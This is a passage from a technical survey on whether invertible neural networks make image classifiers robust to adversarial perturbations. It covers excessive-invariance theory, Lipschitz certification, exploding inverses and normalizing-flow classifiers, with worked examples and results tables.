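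The resulting theorem concerns an attacker who changes the distribution of the images. Let I_train be mutual information on the training distribution and I_adv mutual information after the attacker's shift. The theorem assumes an invertible network and three further conditions:

- Training has fully succeeded, so I_train(y; nuisance) = 0.
- The shift adds no class information to the nuisance variables: I_adv(y; nuisance) ≤ I_train(y; nuisance).
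- Knowing the nuisance variables does not make the logits more informative about the class: I_adv(y; logits | nuisance) ≤ I_adv(y; logits).

The proof is short. Mutual information is never negative, so the nuisance variables must still carry none after the shift. The chain rule then gives I_adv(y; x) = I_adv(y; logits | nuisance), which is at most I_adv(y; logits). But the network computes the logits from the image, so they can't carry more information than the image does. The two amounts are therefore equal:

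I_adv(y; logits) = I_adv(y; x)

The logits thus keep all the class information that the shifted images contain. Both the paper and the thesis state a stronger result, with I_train(y; x) on the right-hand side, which would mean that the logits keep all the class information in the original images. The proof doesn't establish this stronger result, which is false in general. If an attacker replaces every image with the same grey square, all the conditions hold but no class information remains.

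### Results on MNIST

Jacobsen and colleagues tested the new loss only on MNIST. In one experiment, they held a digit's logits fixed and gradually moved its nuisance variables towards those of another digit. In the network trained with cross-entropy, the image turned into the other digit while the logits stayed the same, whereas in the network trained with the new loss, the image showed the original digit throughout.

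They also built a benchmark, shiftMNIST, to test the kind of shift the theorem describes. Each training image contains a planted feature that identifies the digit, either a pixel that encodes it or a background texture. In the test images, the planted feature is unrelated to the digit. A classifier that relied on that feature alone would be wrong about 90% of the time, while one that had learned the shapes of the digits would lose little accuracy. The error rates after the shift were as follows.

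| Planted feature | ResNet, cross-entropy | Invertible, cross-entropy | Invertible, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel code | 73.80% | 57.09% | 34.73% |
| Texture | 87.83% | 73.71% | 59.99% |

With the same loss, the invertible network's error rate was 17 percentage points lower than the ResNet's on the pixel code and 14 points lower on the texture. Switching to the new loss lowered it by another 22 and 14 points. These large improvements support the claim that cross-entropy leaves useful features unused. But the best classifier still misclassified more than a third of the digits in one test and three-fifths in the other, on a dataset where error rates are ordinarily below 1%. Either training had left information about the digit in the nuisance variables, or the logits contained the digit's shape in a form that the classifier couldn't use.

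Changing the pixel code alters only a pixel or two, so this shift is a small perturbation in the ℓ0 norm. But shiftMNIST randomises the code, whereas an attacker would choose the value most likely to cause a misclassification.

### From information to correct answers

The theorem guarantees that information is preserved, but not that the classifier is accurate. Suppose an attacker alters every picture so that the classifier labels cats as dogs and dogs as cats. Anyone who knows about the swap can still identify the animal perfectly from the logits, so the logits carry the full 1 bit. The nuisance variables can remain uninformative about the animal, and all the theorem's conditions hold, yet the classifier is wrong on every image. An attacker using small perturbations wants this outcome, and the theorem is compatible with a robust accuracy of zero.

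Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) showed in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* that keeping all the information in an image does not guarantee accurate classification, even when the image has not been attacked. They gave the top halves of MNIST digits to an invertible network made of coupling layers and trained it to make the digits as hard as possible for a linear classifier to recognise. A linear classifier is right about 85% of the time on the raw pixels, but it did worse on the network's output, which contained the same information. They compare this to a losslessly compressed image file, whose raw bits would be of little use to a linear classifier.

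The theorem's conditions also restrict the attacker, and the condition on the logits and nuisance variables together restricts the attacker more than it may appear to. In the fruit example, let colour be a = 1 for yellow and −1 for red, and let shape be b = 1 for long and −1 for round. A banana is then (1, 1) and a tomato is (−1, −1). An affine coupling layer can multiply the second number by the first, which gives the code (a, ab). Since a is never zero, dividing ab by a recovers b.

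Suppose the network outputs a, the colour, as its logit and ab as its nuisance variable. Since ab = 1 for every fruit in the training set, no nuisance classifier, however powerful, can learn anything from it. The logit also identifies every training fruit correctly. The network therefore meets both aims of the new loss perfectly, even though it decides by colour alone.

Now an attacker paints each fruit yellow or red at random. A red banana gets the code (−1, −1) and a yellow tomato gets (1, −1). A nuisance value of −1 shows that colour and shape disagree, but not which fruit it is. The classifier is right only half the time. The shape can still be recovered by multiplying the two numbers, but not from either number alone. The theorem excludes this case by assumption, so removing class information from the nuisance variables does not by itself make a classifier use every feature that indicates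 the class.

Behrmann concedes that the conditions may be hard to verify or unrealistic in real applications, and gives shiftMNIST as a case where they hold. But random paint is the same type of shift as a randomised pixel code. Whether the conditions hold depends on both the attack and how the trained network arranges its code, so a defender can't check them before knowing the attack.

### Do more features mean more robustness?

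If a classifier uses every feature, an attacker would intuitively have to change all of them, which should take a larger perturbation. This is true for some norms and some features. Suppose there are 100 features, each equal to 1 for one class and −1 for the other. If a classifier uses only one of them, an attacker can reach its decision boundary by changing that feature by 1. If it sums all 100, reaching the boundary takes an ℓ2 change of at least 10. In the ℓ∞ norm, however, a change of 1 is enough for both classifiers, because changing all 100 features by 1 has the same ℓ∞ size as changing one.

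Weak features can make a classifier easier to fool. Suppose a classifier sums one feature of size 1 and 10,000 features of size 0.001, all pointing to the right class. Its score is 1 + 10 = 11. An ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 0.01 can shift every feature by 0.01, which lowers the score by 0.01 × 10,001, or about 100, and reverses the answer. If the classifier used only the strong feature, the same attacker could lower its score only from 1 to 0.99. Using all the class information therefore helps only if the classifier weights each feature to suit the attack.

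*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) provides better evidence that excessive invariance and weakness to small perturbations occur together. The paper studies the set of all images that a network assigns to a given class with more than 90% confidence. It samples this set by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the confidence passes the threshold, then estimates the number of directions in which the samples vary substantially.

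For a CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% ordinary accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, the samples varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of one class varied in about 10. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the samples varied in over 130,000 of 150,528 directions. A similar test used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. Images that CLIP matched strongly to gibberish varied in as many directions as images that it matched to a real phrase, more than 135,000 in both cases.

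Salvatore and colleagues argue that a class region with so many dimensions fills so much of the image space that every image lies close to it. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional class regions had higher robust accuracy, and their class regions lay further from other images. This supports the idea that the two failures share a cause, although a correlation across 18 networks can't establish it.

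The simplified model also does not fully explain real attacks. It treats a class region as an ellipsoid in a space with as many dimensions as a CIFAR-10 image. As the ellipsoid gains dimensions, the average squared distance to it from a random point falls from about 500 to about 50. The distance itself is then about 7, roughly 14 times the usual ℓ2 bound of 0.5 on attacks.

Invertibility does not shrink these regions. In the fully invertible RevNet, fixing all 1,000 logits still leaves 149,528 directions in which the code can vary. The new loss keeps class information out of those directions for images like the training images, but it does not train the classifier to avoid confident answers on noise.

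Neither the paper by Jacobsen and colleagues, including its appendices, nor Behrmann's later thesis chapter on the method reports a norm-bounded attack on a classifier trained with the new loss. A direct test of robust accuracy under PGD would have shown whether reading more features makes small perturbations less effective. Behrmann leaves open how to measure invariance in a way that allows comparison between models, and how to extend the theory to attacks that change the output slightly instead of leaving it fixed. For future work, Behrmann recommends invertible residual networks, because their design limits how much both the network and its inverse can amplify a change in the input.

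## Does invertibility limit what a small perturbation can do?

Invertibility prevents two different inputs from producing the same code, but it sets no limit on how far apart the codes of two nearly identical inputs may lie. A coupling layer with two inputs is enough to show this:

z₁ = x₁ + 100·x₂, z₂ = x₂

Subtracting 100·z₂ from z₁ recovers x₁, so the layer is exactly invertible. Suppose a classifier outputs "cat" when z₁ is positive and "dog" when it is negative. The input (1, 0) has the code (1, 0), so the output is "cat". If an attacker changes x₂ by −0.02, the code becomes (−1, −0.02) and the output flips to "dog". Lowering x₂ by more than 0.01 is enough to flip it.

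Like every additive coupling layer, this one preserves volume. It turns a unit square into a sliver about 100 long and 1/100 wide, which still has an area of 1. Preserving volume only requires that shrinking in one direction offset stretching in another.

A much more robust classifier could use the same code. It would take the sign of z₁ − 100·z₂, which is the sign of x₁, so an attacker would have to change x₁ by 1 to flip it. Both classifiers use the same invertible layer, so invertibility cannot explain why only one is fragile.

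Any classifier can form part of an invertible network. One zero per class is appended to the image, as in the injective i-RevNet, and an additive coupling layer adds the classifier's logits to those zeros. The output contains both the unchanged image and the logits, so the network is invertible but makes the same predictions as the original classifier. If that classifier were GoogLeNet, the network would still misclassify the altered panda as a gibbon. Invertibility alone therefore does not guarantee robustness to small perturbations.

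### How strongly trained networks stretch

Jacobsen and colleagues measured how much their bijective i-RevNet stretches small input changes by computing the singular values of its Jacobian at one ImageNet image, which they describe as typical. Of the 150,528 singular values, the largest 1,000 account for 80% of the sum of squares and the largest 10,000 for 97%. In a network that preserved all distances, these shares would be 0.7% and 6.6%. By these figures, the network stretches changes along its top 1,000 directions about 60 times as much, in root-mean-square terms, as changes along the bottom 140,000.

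Along most directions, then, even a large change to the image barely changes the code. Conversely, a tiny change to the code can produce a very different image, which is why Jacobsen and colleagues call the inversion ill-conditioned. Their explicit formula for the inverse still had a relative error of only 5 × 10⁻⁶ on images of pure noise.

These measurements concern the code rather than the logits, so they don't show that an attack would succeed. Bai, Bagchi and Inouye (2020), in *Exploring Adversarial Examples via Invertible Neural Networks*, attacked an invertible residual network trained on CIFAR-10. They first made the whole network invertible by replacing its lossy readout with reflections and leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative numbers by a small factor instead of setting them to zero. The resulting network classified 90.00% of unaltered images correctly. The table gives its accuracy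 under attack, with the average ℓ2 change to the image and to the code that enters the readout, after normalisation.

| Attack | Accuracy | Change to image | Change to code |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step, ℓ∞ bound 8/255 | 20.98% | 1.73 | 25.3 |
| PGD, ℓ∞ bound 8/255 | 7.71% | 1.52 | 23.9 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 7.81% | 0.085 | 1.9 |

The network was about as easy to fool as an ordinary undefended one. The Carlini-Wagner attack needed an average change of 0.085, about a sixth of the ℓ2 bound that RobustBench uses for CIFAR-10. In all three attacks, the code moved roughly 15 to 22 times as far as the image.

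Bai and colleagues also designed an attack that minimizes the change to the code instead of the image. It moved the code by 0.06 on average, but the image by 9.6. The same network therefore stretches some changes about 16-fold and shrinks others about 160-fold.

### A guarantee from the margin

To guarantee that a small perturbation won't change the predicted class, a defender needs a limit on how far the perturbation can move the logits. Let L be the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of the map from images to logits, and let the margin m be the gap between the two highest logits. A perturbation δ with ℓ2 norm ‖δ‖ moves the logits by at most L·‖δ‖ in ℓ2 distance.

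Suppose the perturbation lowers the top logit by a and raises a rival by b. The answer can change only if a + b is at least m. The shortest move that achieves this splits the work equally, with a = b = m/2, and its length is √((m/2)² + (m/2)²) = m/√2. An attacker therefore needs L·‖δ‖ ≥ m/√2, which means that no perturbation smaller than

m / (√2·L)

can change the answer. For logits of 2, 1 and 0.1, the margin is 1. If L = 1, the answer is safe against every perturbation smaller than 0.71. If L = 100, the safe radius is only 0.0071.

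Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that computing this certificate takes a single run of the network. The certificate holds against every possible attack within the radius, so gradient masking cannot inflate it. According to *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022), no larger radius can be certified from the margin and L alone. The certificate guarantees only that the answer will stay the same within the radius, and that answer may still be wrong.

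Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and with a certificate that reaches a stated radius. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) explain in *LiST* that this is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, unlike the result of an attack.

A large margin is weak evidence of robustness if L is unknown. Brau and colleagues compared two classifiers on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but the margin fell to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07, which implies that L is at least 100. The other classifier had an L of 1, so it needed a margin of only about 0.34 for its certified radius of 0.24. Rescaling the logits doesn't help either. Chiron and colleagues note that dividing them all by 10 divides both the margin and L by 10, leaving the radius unchanged.

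### Why invertible residual networks certify so little

Finding a network's exact Lipschitz constant is computationally intractable in general, but multiplying the constants of its layers gives an upper limit. Invertible residual networks come with such limits by design. Their blocks compute x + g(x), where g has a Lipschitz constant of at most c. If two inputs are a distance d apart, their corrections differ by at most c·d, so the outputs are between (1 − c)·d and (1 + c)·d apart. After n blocks, this gives

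Lipschitz constant of the network ≤ (1 + c)ⁿ

Lipschitz constant of the inverse ≤ (1 − c)⁻ⁿ

With c = 0.9 and n = 50, the limits are about 9 × 10¹³ for the network and 10⁵⁰ for its inverse. Even if the readout adds no stretching, a margin of 10 certifies a radius of only 8 × 10⁻¹⁴. The smallest possible change to an 8-bit image, one brightness step in one pixel value, has size 0.004, so the certificate doesn't cover any change that such an image could store.

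The CIFAR-10 classifiers of Behrmann and colleagues do slightly better. They apply the limit of 0.9 to each of the three convolutions in g, so the constant of g is at most 0.9³, or about 0.73. But the networks have 54 blocks, so their forward limit is still about 7 × 10¹². Behrmann and colleagues called a benefit for adversarial robustness only "plausible".

Lowering the limit for 50 blocks to 2 would require a c of about 0.014, and tighter constraints reduce accuracy. When Bai and colleagues lowered c from 0.9 to 0.5 in their fully invertible classifier, its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 90.00% to 83.31%. With c at 0.1, accuracy was 65.72%.

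Behrmann recommended these networks because the limit on the inverse is meant to curb excessive invariance. The limit guarantees a minimum distance between the codes of two different images, but with c = 0.9 and n = 50 the codes may be 10⁵⁰ times closer together than the images. It also applies only to the complete code, so two very different images may still have identical logits.

The product of the layers' constants is usually far too high a bound on how much the network can stretch a perturbation. A perturbation would grow that much only if every block stretched it to the limit in a direction that the next block also stretched to the limit. In *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024), a network with a separate limit on each layer could fit the line y = 50x only when the overall limit was about 100, twice the slope of the line.

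Better designs can narrow this gap without giving up invertibility. *Monotone, Bi-Lipschitz, and Polyak-Lojasiewicz Networks* (2024) introduces BiLipNet, an invertible network with certified upper and lower limits on how much it stretches the distance between inputs. With stretching limited to between 0.1 and 10, BiLipNet fitted a sudden step much more closely to the best possible fit than networks with layer-by-layer limits did. However, fitting a step is much easier than classifying photographs.

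### Layers that never stretch distances

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants does not grow with depth if each constant is 1. A layer that multiplies its input by an orthogonal matrix only rotates or reflects it, so a stack of 100 such layers still has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. A network that alternates these layers with nonlinear functions that never stretch distances, such as ReLU or the absolute value, is called a 1-Lipschitz network.

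Keeping the matrices orthogonal during training is difficult. One solution is to compute each matrix from unconstrained numbers with a formula that always yields an orthogonal matrix. In two dimensions, for example, the formula can turn a single number t into a rotation by the angle t, so the layer remains a rotation however training changes t. Such formulas are harder to apply to convolutions, but *Orthogonium* (2025), a software library of orthogonal layers, reports a slowdown of only about 10% on ImageNet-scale training.

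A 1-Lipschitz network also needs large margins, or its certificates will be correct but tiny. Many training losses therefore subtract an offset from the score of the correct class, typically √2·ε for a target radius ε. The correct class must then outscore every other class by at least that offset for the image to count as correctly classified in the loss.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) compares its network of the same name with earlier ones, including AOL (2022) and BRONet (2025). The CIFAR-10 results below give certified accuracy at ℓ2 radii of about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. Some networks were also trained on images generated by a diffusion model.

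| Network | Artificial images | Ordinary accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | no | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

The best LipNeXt model provably resists every perturbation of size up to 0.42 on more than half of the test images. Without artificial images, AOL has the lowest ordinary accuracy but the highest certified accuracy at the largest radius, which is the usual trade-off.

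Certified accuracies on ImageNet are lower. A LipNeXt with 2 billion parameters reached 57.0% ordinary accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255, compared with 52.3% and 40.7% for BRONet. Another version, trained for a radius of 1, reached 41.0% and 22.4%. A change of size 1 spread evenly over a whole ImageNet photograph shifts each pixel value by less than one brightness step.

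The certificate itself does not force this loss of accuracy. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (2023) proves that for any decision boundary a Lipschitz function can produce, there is a function with the same boundary that the method certifies tightly. For two classes, one such function uses the distance to the boundary as its score. The theorem shows that such a function exists, but not how to train a network to find it.

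Certificates also depend on correct software. Brau and colleagues describe flaws that Tobler and colleagues found in one certifier by formally verifying it. They built a model that the software certified as robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that radius. The standard method for estimating a layer's largest stretching factor is a more general danger because it approaches the true value from below. If it stops early, L is too small and the certified radius is too large.

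### Which 1-Lipschitz networks are invertible?

None of the networks in the table is invertible, although most use orthogonal or nearly orthogonal layers. The networks lose information between those layers. LipNeXt takes the absolute value of some channels, so −2 and 2 both become 2, and at the end it replaces each channel with its overall length. Another common choice, MinMax, sorts pairs of numbers, so (3, 1) and (1, 3) produce the same result.

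A residual design does not guarantee an inverse. In one dimension, a type of 1-Lipschitz residual layer called CPL can compute x − 2·ReLU(x), which equals −|x|. The residual term, −2·ReLU(x), has a Lipschitz constant of 2, whereas a constant below 1 would guarantee that the layer is invertible.

A network of orthogonal layers with leaky ReLUs between them, such as the readout that Bai and colleagues built, is both invertible and 1-Lipschitz. But an additive coupling network, such as the bijective i-RevNet, can be both only if it preserves every distance. It preserves volume, so shrinking in one direction requires stretching in another, which a 1-Lipschitz network cannot do. A coupling network that preserves every distance can only rotate, reflect or shift the image, so the classifier is no more powerful than its readout.

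An invertible residual network can avoid this problem because it does not preserve volume. Dividing the output of every block by 1 + c makes the whole network 1-Lipschitz and keeps it invertible. However, this only rescales the output, so the certified radius is as small as before. With c = 0.9, 50 blocks divide the final margin by about 9 × 10¹³.

### Exploding inverses

A network that shrinks some direction almost to nothing can fail in a different way, because its inverse has to enlarge that direction again and enlarges the rounding errors with it. Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2021) showed in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks* that common invertible networks can become impossible to invert on a computer, even though the formula for the inverse is correct.

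One example is a coupling layer that multiplies v by 0.1 and adds 0.123456789. Starting from v = 1, ten such layers produce about 0.137, of which the starting value contributes only 10⁻¹⁰. A standard 32-bit number keeps about seven significant digits, so that contribution is lost to rounding. Running the layers backwards multiplies any rounding error by 10 at each step, or by 10 billion in total.

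How much a coupling layer can amplify a small perturbation depends on its type. An additive layer computes v + t(u), so a change in u affects the second half only through t. The Lipschitz constants of the layer and its inverse are therefore at most 1 plus that of t. This bound holds for all inputs, but it can be large. For the layer at the start of this section it is 101, close to the layer's actual Lipschitz constant of about 100.

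An affine layer computes s(u)·v + t(u), so a change in u also changes the factor that multiplies v, and the effect grows with v. If s has a slope of 0.25, raising u by 0.01 shifts the output by 0.01 when v = 4 and by 10 when v = 4,000. Since v can be arbitrarily large, no single limit on the shift holds for all inputs. The inverse has the same problem, and because it also divides by s(u), a small change can have a very large effect even for ordinary values of v if s(u) is close to zero.

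Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues tested two normalizing flows, which are invertible networks trained to assign a probability density to each image. Glow uses affine coupling layers, and Residual Flow uses invertible residual blocks. Both were trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives the share of images for which running the network forwards and then backwards produced an infinite error.

| Images | Glow | Residual Flow |
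|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 0% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0% | 0% |
| Scenes (Places) | 24.9% | 0% |
| Textures | 37.0% | 0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 38.9% | 0% |
| Uniform noise | 100% | 0% |

Glow inverted CIFAR-10 images almost perfectly, with an average error of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. Residual Flow had a larger error on these images, 0.029, but its inversion never failed. Glow's inversion sometimes did, and these failures were hard to anticipate because there were no signs of them during training.

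Failures can also occur right next to the training images. Flows normally train on images with random noise, smaller than one brightness step, added to every pixel value. Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues took a photograph of a face and used PGD to find the noise, within the range used in training, that made the network's reconstruction worst. The altered photograph looked the same as the original, but two affine models failed completely to reconstruct it, while a Residual Flow remained stable.

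### Exploding inverses in classifiers

A flow's training objective discourages extreme shrinking, at least around the training images, but an ordinary classification loss does not. Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues trained coupling networks as CIFAR-10 classifiers, with and without two penalties against instability. The stretching factors below are the smallest and largest singular values of the map from image to code.

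| Layers | Penalty | Accuracy | Reconstruction error | Smallest factor | Largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | none | 89.73% | 0.043 | 0.061 | 4,400 |
| Additive | finite differences | 89.71% | 0.0011 | 0.087 | 26 |
| Additive | flow objective | 89.52% | 0.00099 | 0.039 | 66 |
| Affine | none | 89.07% | infinite | 1.9 × 10⁻¹² | 1,700 |
| Affine | finite differences | 89.47% | 0.00096 | 0.096 | 15 |
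| Affine | flow objective | 89.71% | 0.0013 | 0.035 | 77 |

Without a penalty, the affine network shrank changes in one direction so strongly that its inverse would enlarge a rounding error of 10⁻⁷ to about 50,000. This problem did not show up in its accuracy. The additive network remained invertible but stretched some input changes 4,400-fold, so a stable inverse does not mean that small perturbations have small effects.

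The finite-difference penalty moves an input slightly in a random direction, measures how far the output moves, and penalises large movements. It does the same for the inverse. Applying it at every tenth training step made training 26% slower. The flow objective adds a small amount of the loss used to train normalizing flows, which penalises very small stretching factors and large outputs. Adding too much of this loss lowers accuracy, which fell to 83.28% in one affine network.

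Both penalties work only near the training images. They greatly reduced the largest stretching factor with almost no loss of accuracy, but they provide no certificate. Even with a factor of 26, a perturbation of size 0.5 could move the code by 13.

Making a network stable everywhere requires changing its architecture. In additive layers, limiting the Lipschitz constant of t is enough. In affine layers, keeping the scale between 0.5 and 1 helps but doesn't guarantee stability everywhere, and one of the two affine models that failed on the face photograph had this restriction. Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues recommend Residual Flows when the inverse has to work on unfamiliar data, although the Lipschitz constraint makes these networks less flexible.

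### What a failed inverse means for a density

A flow computes the density of an image x from its code F(x) and its Jacobian J:

log density of x = log density of F(x) + log |det J(x)|

The last term corrects for how much the network expands or compresses volume near x. The formula is valid only if the network is invertible. When rounding errors give different images the same code, running the network forwards still produces a number, but that number is no longer a probability density. Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues therefore warn that methods which use Glow's densities to detect unfamiliar images may be unreliable.

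This matters for any defence that rejects images with abnormal densities, because the attacker chooses the image. Training stabilises the inverse only near the training data, and an attacker can search elsewhere or, as in the experiment with faces, look for weak points nearby. Sometimes the calculation fails visibly, as when an affine flow trained on a simple two-dimensional dataset returned "not a number" as the density of points outside the training region. In standard computer arithmetic, comparing that value with a threshold always gives "false", so a program that rejects only densities below the threshold would accept the input.

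A defender can check for this by running the network backwards and rejecting any image it fails to reconstruct. This catches inputs on which the inverse has failed, but a successful reconstruction does not indicate whether the image is typical of its class.

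## How can an invertible network classify by the likelihood of the image?

A generative classifier picks the class under which the image is most likely. This requires a probability density over images for each class, and an invertible network can compute one exactly.

### From a code to a density

A density is probability per unit of length, area or volume. Suppose the function F(x) = 4x − 2 turns a pixel value x into a code z, and the codes follow the standard Gaussian, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This curve peaks at z = 0, where the density is 0.399.

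A pixel value of 0.5 has the code 0. The interval of width 0.01 around 0.5 maps to an interval of width 0.04 around 0, which contains a probability of about 0.04 × 0.399 = 0.016. Because F is invertible, no other pixel values land there, so the original interval must contain the same probability. The density at x = 0.5 is therefore 0.016 / 0.01 = 1.6, four times the density of its code. (Densities can exceed 1, although probabilities can't.)

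The same argument works for any smooth invertible function if the interval is small enough:

density of x = density of F(x) × |slope of F at x|

This is the change-of-variables formula. For a whole image, the slope becomes |det J(x)|, the factor by which the network expands volume near x. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of two terms, which is the log density that flows use.

Calculating the determinant of an arbitrary 3,072 × 3,072 matrix for every CIFAR-10 image would be slow. An affine coupling layer makes it easy because its Jacobian has only zeros on one side of the diagonal, so the determinant is the product of the scales s(u). For example, a layer that multiplies two numbers by 2 and 3 expands volume sixfold. The logarithms of the determinants of successive layers are added together.

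To train a normalizing flow, researchers choose a simple density for its codes and adjust the network to maximize the average log density of the training images. *STARFlow* (2025), which describes a flow for generating large images, explains the two terms of this log density as a reward for sending images to dense regions of the code space and a penalty for shrinking volume too much.

The single pixel shows how they balance. Let F(x) = a(x − 0.5), and suppose the pixel has mean 0.5 and standard deviation σ. The average log density is then

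log a − a²σ²/2 + constant

The first term increases with a, while the second decreases. Their sum is highest at a = 1/σ. If σ = 0.25, training reaches a = 4, the value used in the function above. Without the first term, training would shrink a to zero and map every image to the peak of the curve.

### One Gaussian per class

To turn a flow into a classifier, researchers replace the single Gaussian with one per class, each with its own learned centre. The density of an image under a class is the density of its code under that class's Gaussian, multiplied by |det J(x)|. Bayes' rule converts these densities into class probabilities:

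P(class | x) = P(class) × p(x | class) / sum of the same product over all classes

The factor |det J(x)| appears in every product, so it cancels. If all classes are equally common and all Gaussians equally wide, the most probable class is the one whose centre is nearest to the code.

Suppose the code has two coordinates, with the centre for cats at (1, 0) and the centre for dogs at (−1, 0). An image with the code (0.5, 0) has a squared distance of 0.25 from the cat centre and 2.25 from the dog centre. Each density is exp(−squared distance / 2) / (2π). The table compares this image with one whose code is (0.5, 6).

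| Code | Density under "cat" | Density under "dog" | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | 0.14 | 0.052 | 73% |
| (0.5, 6) | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 73% |

If each image must show one of the two animals, both probably show cats. But the second code is about 66 million times less likely than the first under either class, so the second image probably shows neither animal.

### What the density was meant to add

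A softmax classifier could report only the 73%, because its probabilities must add up to 1 for any input. Mackowiak and colleagues point out that a generative classifier can also distinguish an image that fits both classes from one that fits neither. It could then reject adversarial examples if they fitted no class.

In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) give another reason why a generative classifier might be harder to fool. It cannot discard any part of the input, whereas an ordinary classifier can ignore whatever is irrelevant to the class. Every coordinate of the code affects the density, so there are no nuisance variables that an attacker can alter unnoticed.

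This is true of the density but not of the classification. In the example, changing the second coordinate from 0 to 6 did not change the class probabilities. When the Gaussians are equally wide, only movement along the directions that separate their centres can change these probabilities, and 1,000 centres have at most 999 such directions. An ImageNet code has 150,528 coordinates, so at least 149,529 directions have no effect on the predicted class. This is almost exactly the number of nuisance variables in the fully invertible RevNet. With Gaussians of different widths, more directions would affect the class probabilities. With equal widths, the extra information can protect the classifier only through a likelihood test that rejects images with abnormal densities.

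### Why maximum likelihood neglects the label

The obvious way to train such a model is maximum likelihood, which raises the density of each training image under its own class. With fixed class frequencies, this is equivalent to minimizing

−log p(x, y) = −log p(x) − log P(y | x)

The first term measures how well the model predicts the image, and the second measures how well it predicts the class from the image. The two terms differ enormously in size.

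Researchers report the first term in bits per dimension, the average number of bits that an ideal compression scheme built on the model would need for each pixel value. An uncompressed 8-bit image needs 8. A good flow needs about 3.5 for CIFAR-10, or more than 10,000 bits for an image of 3,072 pixel values. The label carries at most log₂ C bits for C classes, which is only 3.3 bits for ten classes.

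A model that ignores the class therefore has a loss only about 0.03% higher than one that predicts it perfectly, a difference of 0.001 bits per dimension. But a confident mistake can increase the loss without limit. Giving the correct class a probability of one in a million adds 20 bits, six times as much as ignoring the class. Maximum likelihood training therefore does little to separate the classes and somewhat favors letting them overlap.

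Fetaya and colleagues tested this with a version of Glow and three training methods. The basic method used maximum likelihood with one Gaussian per class. The reweighted method divided the image term by 3,072 for CIFAR-10 and added an unscaled classification term. The split method reserved a few coordinates of the code for the class, as in the fully invertible RevNet, and modelled the rest with Gaussians that depend on both the class and the reserved coordinates.

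| Training | MNIST accuracy | MNIST bits/dim | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 bits/dim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 96.9% | 0.95 | 56.8% | 3.47 |
| Reweighted | 99.0% | 1.10 | 83.2% | 3.54 |
| Split | 99.3% | 1.00 | 84.0% | 3.53 |

Fetaya and colleagues padded the images with channels of random noise, so these bits per dimension are not exactly comparable with other papers' figures, but the rows can be fairly compared with each other. On CIFAR-10, the best variant gained 27 percentage points of accuracy but needed 0.06 more bits per dimension, or about 180 more bits per image. That is about 55 times the most information the label could provide, so the overall likelihood got worse even though accuracy improved. The variant's accuracy of 84.0% was still far below that of ordinary classifiers.

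Fetaya and colleagues tried replacing the Gaussians with Laplace and Cauchy distributions, which penalise a code far from its centre less severely, and saw no significant difference.

### The information-bottleneck loss

Ardizzone and colleagues derived a loss with an adjustable balance between the two terms. They started from the information bottleneck principle, which in mathematical form means choosing a code z that minimises

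I(x; z) − β · I(y; z)

Here β sets how much the class matters. Applying this to an invertible network seems impossible, because the code determines the image exactly, which makes the first term infinite. If x is a number between 0 and 1, a code that locates it to within a thousandth carries about 10 bits, and one that locates it to within a millionth carries about 20. A code that gives x exactly would carry infinitely many.

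They solved this by adding a little random noise to every pixel value before it enters the network. The noise has a standard deviation σ of 0.001, about a quarter of a brightness step. Each image now corresponds to a small cloud of codes, and the code no longer reveals the original image exactly. The volume of the cloud is proportional to σᵈ · |det J(x)|, where d is the number of pixel values.

The mutual information is the overall uncertainty about the noisy code minus the uncertainty that remains when the image is known, which depends on the size of the cloud. For small σ this gives

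I(x; noisy z) ≈ average of [ −log p(z) − log |det J(x)| ] + d · log(1/σ) + constant

The bracket is the flow's ordinary loss, −log p(x). The term d · log(1/σ) is about 30,600 bits for CIFAR-10 and grows without limit as the noise shrinks, but it is the same for every network, so Ardizzone and colleagues dropped it. For an invertible network, the "compression" half of the information bottleneck therefore amounts to modelling the images well, and requires losing only the tiny amount of information that the noise removes.

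For the second half, they used the log probability of the correct class, as in cross-entropy. The complete loss is

−log p(x) − β · log P(y | x)

At β = 1, the two terms add up to plain maximum likelihood. This loss pulls each code towards the centre of its own class but does not push it away from the other centres, so the centres tend to collapse together. A larger β adds that push. As β approaches infinity, only the classification term matters, and the network trains like an ordinary classifier.

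Ardizzone and colleagues got their best CIFAR-10 results at β = 3,072, the number of pixel values. At that setting, the loss is almost identical to the reweighted loss of Fetaya and colleagues, so the information bottleneck mainly justifies the weighting rather than providing a new way to train. Ardizzone and colleagues' higher accuracy probably comes from differences in architecture and training.

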